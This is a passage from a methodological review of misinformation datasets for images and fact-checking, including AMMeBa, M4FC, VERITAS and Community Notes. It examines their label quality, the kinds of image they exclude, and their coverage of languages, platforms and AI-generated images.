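Without the images, TRENT's score on X-POSE fell from 63.1 to 57.6, so the images carry information that the text does not. Running the same test of image relevance on Fakeddit or COSMOS would be an easier alternative to asking people to look at each pair.

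### Which kind of data for which use

The argument for large, roughly labelled datasets applies to training specialised models like TRENT, which need thousands of examples in the style of real posts and can tolerate some wrong labels. It applies less to teams that use large general models without further training, since they don't need a training set of this kind. Random errors in training data partly cancel out, but errors that follow a pattern do harm because the model will learn the pattern. This can happen if, for example, volunteers write notes mainly about one side's politicians.

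Small verified datasets can be enough for training when the task is narrower. The 2,978 training images in M4FC improved three fake-image detectors, which had already been trained on other images and needed only examples of images that circulate in practice.

The case for verified labels is much stronger for testing. A wrong label in a test set changes the score directly, and more data will not correct it. A few hundred carefully checked claims are enough to show that a system fails badly, or that it ignores the image, as VERITE did for the small classifiers. Ranking systems that are only a few points apart calls for several thousand claims with labels as good as those in VERITAS.

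Pooling old quarters of VERITAS would supply more claims, but only quarters after a model's training cutoff are safe from contamination, and each has 1,000 claims. Pooling three of these would reduce the margin of error at 50% accuracy to 1.8 points, but they take nine months to accumulate, and by then there will be newer models to test.

A new dataset can use different standards for its training and test labels. M4FC leaves the extracted training labels as they are and corrects the test set by hand, which is manageable for 1,478 images.

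## Kinds of misleading image the datasets leave out

Even an accurately labeled dataset may cover only part of what fact-checkers see, because its builders decide in advance which images qualify. Finding out what they exclude requires a count of fact-checked images of every kind. The largest such count is AMMeBa, a survey by Dufour and colleagues.

### AMMeBa's count

Between November 2021 and November 2023, 83 raters in India and the United States reviewed 135,838 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites. They worked on the project for 147 days on average, long enough to learn a complicated set of definitions. The work had four stages, and a claim moved to the next stage only if the earlier answers made the later questions relevant.

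| Stage | What raters recorded | Items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the claim depends on media, which kind, and where the original post is | 135,838 claims | 1.8 |
| 1M | Each media item, for claims with several | 5,112 claims | 7.3 |
| 2 | Kind of image and how it misleads, for claims with one image | 32,320 image-claim pairs | 2.6 |
| 2M | The same, for images from claims with several media items | 14,282 image-claim pairs | 1.9 |

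Media counted only if the claim depended on it, meaning that without it the claim would make no sense, lose its evidence, disappear or persuade far fewer people. A stock photograph above a false statement about taxes would not count.

Raters had to treat the fact-check as true and set aside their own opinions, except on visual matters such as whether an image was a plain photograph. This rule kept their politics out of the data, but it also stopped them from recording an image as AI-generated unless the article described it that way. Dufour and colleagues noticed several images with the hallmarks of AI whose fact-checks never mentioned AI.

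About 80% of the claims depended on media. Images were the most common kind until video overtook them in 2022. By November 2023, more than 60% of the claims with media involved a video. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about half of all fact-checks involved video and at most a third relied on still images alone. The number of image fact-checks did not collapse, however. Fact-checkers were publishing more overall, and Dufour and colleagues think the extra effort went mostly to video.

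False context was the most common way the images misled in every period with enough data. Claims written as text in a picture came second, and altered or fabricated pictures third. In most of the false-context cases, the false account was on the picture itself, so anyone who reposted the picture also reposted the claim.

About 80% of images contained text. Composites, such as collages and captioned pictures, outnumbered plain photographs even when Dufour and colleagues counted screenshots separately. They suggest that resharing explains much of this, since each person who passes on a picture may add a caption or take another screenshot. Fake official documents made up less than 10% of images but were increasing. Photographs of screens made up less than 5% and were declining.

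### What the entry rules remove

| Dataset | What gets in | Common kinds that the rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| 5Pils | Articles with "photo", "image" or "picture" in the web address | Most videos, and fake posts, letters or clippings that the address calls by those names |
| VERITE | Still images with a false caption that bears on the picture | Video, images made to deceive, loosely related pictures |
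| M4FC | Authentic images with false captions, and manipulated or fabricated images | Video, claims written as text |
| RW-Post | Images of at least 200 by 200 pixels that matter to the claim | Video, illustrations, perhaps claims written as text |
| AVerImaTeC | Unmanipulated images that the fact-checker examined | Video, altered and AI-generated images, illustrations |
| VERITAS | Text, images and shorter videos | Long videos |

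The largest exclusion is video, which only VERITAS includes. Leaving it out is reasonable for a dataset of images, but scores on the other five datasets don't measure how well a system would handle the most common form of fact-checked media.

The address rule for 5Pils is easy to apply, but it depends on how a newsroom words its headlines. A Factly article about a digital artwork of a giant human skeleton qualified because its address contained the words "real picture". It would have been left out if the address had mentioned only the artwork. Tonglet and colleagues later dropped 16 articles that answered none of their five questions about an image's origin. A claim written as text is likely to be dropped at that step, since it wasn't photographed anywhere.

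VERITE, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, includes almost no examples of the second and third most common kinds of misleading image in AMMeBa. It may also under-represent the most common form of false context, because its builders sometimes replaced images with cleaner copies, which are less likely to have the false account written across them.

*M4FC* cites Dufour and colleagues in describing its two kinds of image as the two most common, but their count puts claims written as text ahead of altered and fabricated images. The order may have changed since 2023 as AI-generated pictures spread, but confirming that would need a newer count. *M4FC* does reflect how common text is in real images. Of its 4,982 images, 3,840 (77%) contain embedded text, close to AMMeBa's 80%.

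RW-Post's size limit probably excludes few images, since people rarely share pictures under 200 pixels wide. The relevance rule matters more. Xu and colleagues kept images needed to check the claim, and a picture made only of words could fail that test because the words can be typed out and checked without it. The same picture passes in AMMeBa, which tests whether the claim would exist without the image.

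### Fake posts, memes, screens and stills

Some images are hard to place under any of these rules, and datasets that admit them may label them in opposite ways.

Online generators can make a screenshot of a post that a politician never wrote. No original photograph exists, so a reverse image search is of little use, and the natural check is to look for the post on the politician's account. AMMeBa labels these screenshots separately, and they fit the VERITAS tag "forged", which is for media that somebody invented by hand. But Rothermel and colleagues count a genuine screenshot of a real post as authentic even if the post contains a fabricated photograph. The two kinds of screenshot could look much the same on a phone, but their authenticity scores would be at opposite ends of the scale.

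Memes are hard to classify when the text and the picture are only loosely connected. One meme in AMMeBa says that Republicans nominated the first Black woman to the US Supreme Court and that Joe Biden blocked her. The text appears beside a portrait of Janice Rogers Brown, an appeals judge who was a possible nominee but was never nominated. Dufour and colleagues classed this as false context, because the text implies that the portrait shows the nominee. Someone else could reasonably class it as a text claim with a decorative portrait, since the statement would be just as false without the picture. M4FC's rules would include the meme only under the first reading.

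Software that looks for signs of editing can miss an altered picture if someone displays it on a monitor and photographs the screen, because the new file has the noise and compression of a real camera. If the software labels the new file authentic, it is correct about the file, but that result doesn't help check the claim made with the picture. One AMMeBa image is a screenshot of a Facebook post that contains a photograph of a screen.

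The display can also be genuine. Another AMMeBa image is a real photograph of a fuel price sign in test mode, which a post presented as showing actual prices. None of the six datasets in the table appears to exclude photographs of screens, but none labels them, so nobody can look up how well a system does on them.

5Pils would probably include a still from a video if people shared it as a photograph, because the fact-checker's headline is likely to call it a photo. It would probably miss the same footage shared as a clip with the same false claim, because the headline is likely to say "video".

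Stills also affect the test results for VERITAS. Rothermel and colleagues gave videos directly to the two newest Gemini models, but gave the other models only five evenly spaced frames and a transcript of the speech. In a five-minute clip those frames are about a minute apart, so a short faked shot could fall between them. This may partly explain why most models did worst on claims with videos. It cannot be the whole reason, because the two Gemini models also made larger errors on videos than on images. With search, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.332 on claims with videos and 0.250 on claims with images.

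### Genuine pictures that give a slanted impression

AMMeBa includes only what fact-checkers chose to write about, which differs from what ordinary users flag. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,979 posts with images from X, in seven languages, that users had flagged with a Community Note. It used Qwen3.5, an open model that reads both text and images, to sort the posts into 25 categories by how they mislead.

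The most common category was "slanted", with more than 7,000 posts, or over a quarter. In these posts the image is often genuine, but the post exaggerates it or draws a conclusion the image does not support. One post said that Apple and Google had banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all their devices, but the news report in its screenshot said that DeepSeek was unavailable in their app stores in Italy and some other countries. Decorative pictures were the second most common category and false context the third.

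Borenstein and colleagues then ran the same model on 3,629 images from AMMeBa, where false context was by far the most common. Decorative pictures were rare because the researchers had sampled only images that played an active part in the claim, but that does not explain why there were fewer slanted ones. Fact-checkers may prefer claims they can refute outright, such as a photograph with the wrong date, to exaggerations they would have to argue about.

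The exact shares are less reliable than the ranking. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the model's labels and accepted 79.3% of them. When the same two labelled about 90 posts themselves, they agreed on the main category for only 65.2%. The AMMeBa sample also contains only a small fraction of the candidate records, because the rest were lost during downloading, filtering and the removal of duplicates.

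Although the estimate is rough, a share of a quarter is a problem for datasets that include only false captions and fake images. A system could do very well on M4FC without having to detect that a true headline does not support the sentence above it.

### AI-generated images

#### How common they are

AI-generated images were a tiny part of AMMeBa until shortly before spring 2023, when a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral. Fact-checkers briefly gave such images extra attention, which Dufour and colleagues measured as the number of separate fact-checks per image. The attention soon faded, but by November 2023 AI-generated images were nearly as common as pictures edited by other means. In 5Pils, which also ends in 2023, fake images remained a small and stable share throughout.

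In the VERITAS data before balancing, AI-generated media had grown to more than 25% of claims by the last quarter of 2025. That figure combines images and videos, so the share for images alone could be higher or lower.

The other source is Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff worked with the University of Westminster on *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 24% of the charity's fact-checks from January 2025 to March 2026 involved confirmed or suspected AI. A year earlier, the share would have been 8%. These figures also cover audio and false statements by chatbots.

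The 24% share includes images only suspected of involving AI. Of the 112 articles in the study, 33 stated without qualification that AI was involved, and 13 more said "almost certainly" or similar. The rest used weaker words such as "likely" or "possible", or did not assess the likelihood. Counting only the 33 would reduce the share to about 7%, and adding the 13 would bring it to about 10%. Anyone building a dataset from such articles has to decide how to label these uncertain cases, and that choice could more than triple the measured share of AI images.

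#### How well systems detect them

Few test results exist for manipulated images, partly because AVerImaTeC and VERITE mostly exclude them. Tonglet and colleagues trained a detector to separate manipulated images from the rest of 5Pils. Its F1 score was 51% on the validation images and 40% on the test images, which are newer. Changes in manipulation methods could explain the drop, but 5Pils has too few manipulated images to be sure.

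M4FC provides a larger test. Without further training, the best of three ready-made detectors had a macro F1 of 70.31% and the worst had 6.41%. Random guessing would score at least 33% on this measure whatever the mix of images, so the 6.41% probably reflects an error in how the detector's answers were read rather than the difficulty of the images. M4FC also puts AI-generated pictures in one class with face swaps and digital art, so a good score does not show that a detector can recognise AI-generated pictures. Its claims predate image generators such as Google's Nano Banana.

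VERITAS is more current, and its records can include a tag for AI-generated media. Rothermel and colleagues report separate results for images, videos, languages and misleading claims, but not for AI-generated media. A researcher with access to the data could calculate that score from the existing records.

Any such score would probably be too favourable, because fact-checkers do not publish every investigation. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues explain that Full Fact often drops inconclusive ones, so its published fact-checks favour fakes that somebody could expose. In 68 of the 112 cases, the evidence included a visible or audible glitch. In a picture of Iranian soldiers leading away captured American airmen, for example, one soldier had three hands. A generated image without such a flaw may never appear in a published fact-check, which would keep it out of these datasets.

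Glitches are also becoming less frequent, and fact-checkers increasingly rely on SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to the output of its AI tools. Fakes identified only by a watermark are much harder to detect for software that analyzes only the picture. Dataset builders could record whether a glitch or a watermark exposed each fake, so that researchers can score software on the two groups separately.

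## Languages, countries, platforms and the supply of fact-checks

An image enters one of these datasets only if a fact-checker chooses it and publishes a verdict, and the dataset builder can then collect the article. Builders can collect more articles by supporting more languages or repairing more links, but they cannot include an image that no fact-checker chose.

M4FC includes images from 29 articles by the Danish organisation TjekDet, but no claims in Danish. Its multilingual test keeps claims in their original language only if that language has at least 40 of them, and it uses English translations for the rest.

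### Whether fact-checks are a fair sample of harmful claims

Dufour and colleagues built their survey, AMMeBa, entirely from fact-checks. They concede that fact-checked claims may not represent all misinformation, but they trust fact-checkers' experience and diligence. They therefore regard fact-checks as a "reasonable sampling" of online misinformation, at least roughly in proportion to its harm, and presume that trends in their data are real. This argument needs four premises, not all of which they state.

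Fact-checkers must know what is circulating. That is plausible for public posts, which anyone can search, but much less so for private messages.

Fact-checkers must also choose claims according to harm. Wang, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2020) provide some related evidence about reach in *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media*. They took a 1% sample of tweets from July 2016 to October 2018 and matched the pictures to images from Snopes articles. They found 9,858 users who had tweeted such an image and compared those tweets with the same users' other tweets.

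| Tweets by these users | Retweeted more than 10 times |
|---|---|
| With an image Snopes rated false, mostly false or miscaptioned | 42% |
| With an image Snopes rated true or mostly true | 43% |
| With any other image | 34% |
| Without an image | 26% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such images increase engagement, but the figures fit equally well with the explanation that Snopes tends to check pictures that have already spread. That explanation would support the premise as far as reach is concerned, but an image can spread widely without doing harm. The images rated true spread just as widely as the false ones, and Snopes also checked the plush toy described as a "palm-sized rabbit", which probably did no harm.

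AMMeBa counts kinds of misleading image, so its results also depend on the assumption that the way an image misleads does not affect its chance of being fact-checked. This is the weakest assumption. Fact-checkers seem to prefer claims they can refute outright, and Full Fact often drops inconclusive investigations. Dufour and colleagues found in their own data that when a fact-check mentions a reverse image search, the search has nearly always succeeded, and they suspect that writers leave out the failures. If newsrooms also abandon whole investigations after a failed search, images whose originals can be found will be over-represented. Many of those are old photographs with a new caption, which belong to the most common category in AMMeBa.

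Finally, generalising from the survey requires its fact-checks to resemble those outside it. Ten of AMMeBa's 166 websites supplied 58% of the fact-checks, and four American sites (Snopes, PolitiFact, Check Your Fact and Lead Stories) supplied 35%. All the articles are in English. Dufour and colleagues write that the kinds of media and manipulation would probably differ in other languages, and that nobody should generalise from their results without further study.

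These objections affect proportions more than trends. If fact-checkers favour old photographs to the same degree every year, a rise in AI-generated images in the data still reflects a rise online. The bias can change, as it did when many fact-checkers covered the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket. But a claim about a trend depends only on the bias staying fairly steady, while a claim such as "most misleading images are out of context" depends on all four premises.

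### Languages

The table compares the composition of the three broadest collections of fact-checks with that of a set of X posts Borenstein and colleagues collected through Community Notes.

| | AMMeBa | VERITAS | M4FC | Community Notes set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 135,838 fact-checks | 25,000 claims | 4,982 articles | 26,979 posts |
| Who chose the claims | 166 websites | 104 organisations | 22 organisations | Users of X |
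| Languages | 1 | 54 | 10 | 7 |
| Share in English | All | 39.0% | 63.8% | 58.6% |
| Largest publisher | Snopes, 11.6% | AFP, 24.8% | Factly, 20.6% | – |

VERITAS has the most languages, but most of them are rare in it. Spanish (10.9%) and Hindi (5.8%) are the most common after English, and 17 of the 54 languages have fewer than 50 claims each over more than six years. If each language kept its average share, a three-month period with 1,000 claims would include about 58 in Hindi, and an accuracy of 50% measured on those claims would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The same period would include at most one claim in each of the rarest languages.

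Rothermel and colleagues report results only for English and for all other languages combined. On claims from the first quarter of 2026, GPT-5.2 with search had an error of 0.261 in English and 0.393 in other languages, and Qwen 3.5 had errors of 0.237 and 0.354. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two errors were nearly equal. More than a quarter of the non-English claims are probably in Spanish or Hindi, so a model could do badly in a language like Swahili without much effect on its non-English score.

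*M4FC* reports scores for each language. Models did best on Telugu, ahead of several languages with far more text online, while GPT-4o mini did worst on Turkish. Telugu makes up 3% of M4FC's claims and Turkish 1%. If the test set has similar proportions, it includes about 44 claims in Telugu and 15 in Turkish, so chance could explain much of the ranking.

A dataset can add languages without adding newsrooms. AFP is the only organisation that supplied 6% or more of the claims in VERITAS, and it publishes some of its checks in several languages. A test on AFP's claims in two languages may therefore cover similar rumours, chosen by the same standards.

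The language of a fact-check also affects how well people can check its label. Evaluators in the first phase of the VERITAS audit covered nine languages. The second phase added evaluators, but Rothermel and colleagues do not list their languages. High agreement in the audit is therefore good evidence for the labels in common languages but weaker evidence for those in rare ones.

Both filters contribute to the dominance of English. *M4FC* notes that English-speaking organisations are more numerous and publish more, which dataset builders cannot change. The rule of 40 claims also moved languages with few claims into the English total, but the effect is small. The four organisations that publish in Danish, Japanese, Greek or Chinese supplied 69 articles, or 1.4% of the dataset.

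### Countries

M4FC draws on 22 organisations in 17 countries, but Factly in India, Fatabyyano in Jordan and PesaCheck in Kenya together supplied 45% of the articles. Four Indian organisations together supplied 31%. None of the 22 is in Brazil or Indonesia, two of the world's most populous countries, and the Portuguese-language claims come from Polígrafo in Portugal. M4FC excludes marked images, which may partly explain the absence of Brazilian organisations, since at least one, Aos Fatos, lays a watermark over the whole picture.

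The second filter also includes how the researchers found articles. They listed the pages of each organisation's website saved by the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, and kept those whose addresses contained words such as "photo" in the relevant language. This left out any page the archive had not saved, which may affect small newsrooms more than large ones.

The M4FC images with a known location come from 159 countries. *M4FC* compares this spread with two older datasets and finds that VERITE leans towards Western countries and 5Pils towards Asia and Africa. M4FC covers both groups of countries better but still has few images from East Asia, South America and Oceania.

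The 159 countries are where people took the photographs, which can be far from where the rumours spread. *M4FC* found that most organisations concentrate on images that supposedly show their own country, though many also checked images that supposedly showed Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. A photograph from a country with no fact-checkers can therefore enter the dataset when somebody elsewhere misuses it, as with the evacuation picture from the Philippines that Factly checked. A rumour that stays within such a country will probably never enter the dataset.

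*M4FC* adds that for Factly and India Today, all the claimed and real locations are in India. This cannot be true of all Factly's work, because the evacuation picture supposedly showed Kabul. The statement may hold for the images in M4FC, or it may overstate a strong tendency. *M4FC* suggests that Indian posts may misrepresent the location of an image less often, or that they may confuse one Indian city with another, which a map of countries cannot show. A system trained mainly on such cases would get little practice at recognising that a photograph comes from another country.

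### Platforms

Of the posts behind the VERITAS claims, 38.4% came from Facebook and 20.5% from X, while each other platform supplied less than 6%. Facebook's share is high partly because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid outside fact-checkers since 2016 to review posts on its platforms, which gives them a reason to look there first. In the data before Rothermel and colleagues balanced it, Facebook's share fell over time and Instagram's rose.

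How the posts were collected also affects the shares, because VERITAS includes a claim only if its builders could download at least one post that contained it. A platform that blocks downloads will therefore seem to have less misinformation than it does. The shares also cover all kinds of claims, so the shares for images alone may be different.

In Wang and colleagues' data, fact-checked images covered only a small part of platform traffic. After removing screenshots and other pictures with a single dominant colour, they searched for 5,789 images from Snopes among more than 500 million images from Twitter, Reddit, the message board 4chan and news articles. They found only 2,129, in about 61,000 posts and articles. Many of the others had probably circulated undetected, because the matching method missed roughly three in ten true matches and the Twitter data was only a 1% sample.

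### Why private messages are nearly absent

WhatsApp messages are encrypted and most groups are private, so fact-checkers and researchers cannot see what is popular. The best evidence comes from public groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join.

Reis, Murai and colleagues (2023), in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp*, studied images from Brazil's 2018 election campaign. An earlier project had searched the web for invitation links to political groups, joined the groups and saved their messages. Software then grouped copies of the same picture by perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short code that stays the same after small changes. This produced 4,524 distinct images, which 17,465 users had posted in 414 groups between August and October 2018.

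To find out which of the images fact-checkers had examined, the earlier project ran a reverse image search on each one and looked for six Brazilian fact-checking sites in the results. If one appeared, a program read the verdict from its page. Reis and colleagues extended the search with Google's image-analysis service and confirmed by hand that the pictures matched. They ended up with 135 images labelled fake, 3% of the total.

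The share of false images in the groups could be higher than 3%, because nobody knows how many of the other 4,389 were false. Reis and colleagues give two reasons why a false image might have no match: fact-checkers may never have examined it, since they favour widely shared content, or they may have published their article without the picture, so the search could not find it. A reverse image search can also miss copies that are cropped or covered with text.

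Reis and colleagues also trained a model to rank images by how likely they were to be fake. In their tests, using this ranking instead of ranking by popularity reduced the work needed to find 80% of the known fakes by up to 40%. But the model learned to separate the 135 known fakes from unchecked images, some of which were also fake. Its score may therefore partly measure how closely an image resembles those that Brazilian fact-checkers had already chosen. If fact-checkers used the ranking to decide what to check next, the data could become less varied with every round.

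The ranking was meant for WhatsApp Monitor, a website that already listed the most shared images in hundreds of public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. More than a hundred journalists and three fact-checking agencies used the site during the 2018 campaign. Such tools let fact-checkers see more of what people share, but only in public groups, and an image that is popular there may not be popular in family chats.

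Dufour and colleagues describe a related dataset that also links shared images to fact-checks and covers public WhatsApp groups before India's 2019 election as well as Brazil's. They consider it more representative of misleading images than a collection of edited pictures from Reddit, but it does not record how each image misleads.

Even when a newsroom checks a WhatsApp message, VERITAS may leave out its image, because a private message has no public web address from which to download it. VERITAS can include the claim only if someone also posted it on a public platform, such as Facebook, which the record then lists as the source. The dataset may therefore contain some rumours that spread mainly through private messages, but readers cannot tell how many from its platform shares. M4FC uses the image in the fact-check article and does not need the original post, so it could include more of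 these rumours, but it does not publish the platform shares needed to check.

### Community Notes as another source

Community Notes avoids the first filter because any contributor can write a note on a post without waiting for a newsroom to choose it. XFacta uses notes to find false posts, and Borenstein and colleagues used them to study which misleading images fact-checkers leave out. They started from an existing collection of notes, added posts from X's public release, and kept only posts with an image. They dropped notes that other users had rated unhelpful and notes on posts labelled as not misleading. The remaining posts date from January 2021 to January 2026.

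Seven languages qualified because they were common in the source data. English is the most common, followed by Spanish (12.3%), Portuguese (8.4%), Japanese (7.5%), French (5.9%), German (2.6%) and Hebrew (1.0%). The language of the rest is unknown. Hindi and Arabic are not among the seven, although both are well represented in datasets of fact-checks.

#### The taxonomy

Borenstein and colleagues merged earlier classifications of misleading images and tested the result on real posts, adding a category whenever a common kind of post did not fit. One such post showed a map predicting a major earthquake in California within 70 hours. A person labelling it could not tell whether the map was invented, taken out of context or produced by some pseudoscientific method, so the researchers added a category for scientific errors and conspiracies.

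The finished scheme describes each post in six ways:

- whether it is misinformation or something else, such as an advertisement or a scam
- the type of image, such as a news screenshot or a collage
- the emotion that the person posting it wants to provoke
- the role of the image in relation to the text
- the topic and the specific message
- how the image misleads

Two of the researchers labelled about 100 posts and used the category "other" for only one and three posts respectively, so the scheme covers nearly everything, but applying it consistently is harder. On how an image misleads, the language model that labelled the full set matched a human's independent choice for only 49.1% of posts, less often than the two humans matched each other. People accepted far more of the model's labels when they reviewed them, probably because a reviewer can accept a reasonable label even if they would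 have chosen a different one.

#### How the posts differ from fact-checkers' selections

The Community Notes set has a larger share of slanted pictures than AMMeBa, and its kinds of deception vary with language. Portuguese posts more often use merely decorative pictures, which Borenstein and colleagues link to a concentration on sport, celebrities and entertainment. Japanese posts are more often slanted, and many of them promote earthquake predictions. An English-only survey could not have found either pattern, so Dufour and colleagues were right to limit their conclusions to English.

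In both sources, posts about armed conflict often pair a real photograph with the wrong place, time or event. One typical post claimed in 2025 that Yemen was "READY" and showed a Houthi military parade from 2023. Because the pattern appears in both sources, fact-checkers' preferences are unlikely to be the only reason such images are so common in their archives.

Part of the difference between AMMeBa and the notes reflects timing, because the AMMeBa sample ends in October 2023, before much of the growth in AI-generated images. The notes are also selective, since contributors write about what annoys or interests them on a single platform. The set includes only posts that somebody called misleading, so it cannot test whether a system recognises a true claim. It is more useful for measuring what fact-checkers overlook than for replacing their verdicts.

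### The supply since 2025

Rothermel and colleagues found that the number of new ClaimReview entries rose until the first quarter of 2025 and then fell. Their chart uses data retrieved by the end of 2025, so the fall covers three quarters. Publishers sometimes add entries long after an article appears, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise. The count also includes only fact-checks with ClaimReview markup, so a newsroom that stopped adding the markup but published as much as before would look the same as one that had closed.

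Two changes in 2025 reduced the incentives for this work. In January, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on users' notes. In mid-June, Google announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview summaries in search results, which had been a visible reward for filling in the form. The fall in entries had begun by the second quarter, so Google's announcement can hardly have started it, though it may have prolonged it. Meta's decision fits the timing better, but it applied only to the United States, while the entries come from around the world. Rothermel and colleagues have the counts for each publisher, so comparing American publishers with the rest would help test whether Meta's decision explains the fall.

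Hundreds of fact-checking projects were still active in the Reporters' Lab's 2026 census. VERITAS includes entries dated up to the end of March 2026, so the data could still be collected then. The VERITAS paper lists two risks to future batches: Google or Data Commons could stop supporting ClaimReview, or fact-checking organisations could close.

Losing one route would not end collection, since Rothermel and colleagues can also read the markup on publishers' own pages. Fact-Check Insights is another copy, but it was not fully independent of Google either. Ryan notes that, at least as of 2024, the Reporters' Lab maintained it with support from the Google News Initiative.

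#### How far the supply could fall

VERITAS needs roughly 4,000 ClaimReview entries per quarter, so the supply could fall to about that level before the dataset had too few claims. It needed about 36,000 claims with agreed verdicts to fill 25 quarters, or 1,440 per quarter. That is more than the 1,000 it releases each quarter because many attempts to rewrite false claims as true ones fail. Judging by the rejection rates at each step, about 36% of ClaimReview entries yield a usable claim.

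Between 2016 and early 2026, an average quarter brought about 9,700 entries, and the peak must have been higher. The total could therefore probably fall by more than half before VERITAS ran short. Rothermel and colleagues did run short, and left out the years before 2020 because they had too few fact-checks from that period.

Languages with only two or three claims per quarter would disappear long before then, and claims with images might too if platforms made posts harder to download. If the markup disappeared, builders could still collect articles directly from publishers' websites, as M4FC's builders did. That approach needs custom software and manual checks, and M4FC used it for 22 organisations, compared with the 104 in VERITAS.
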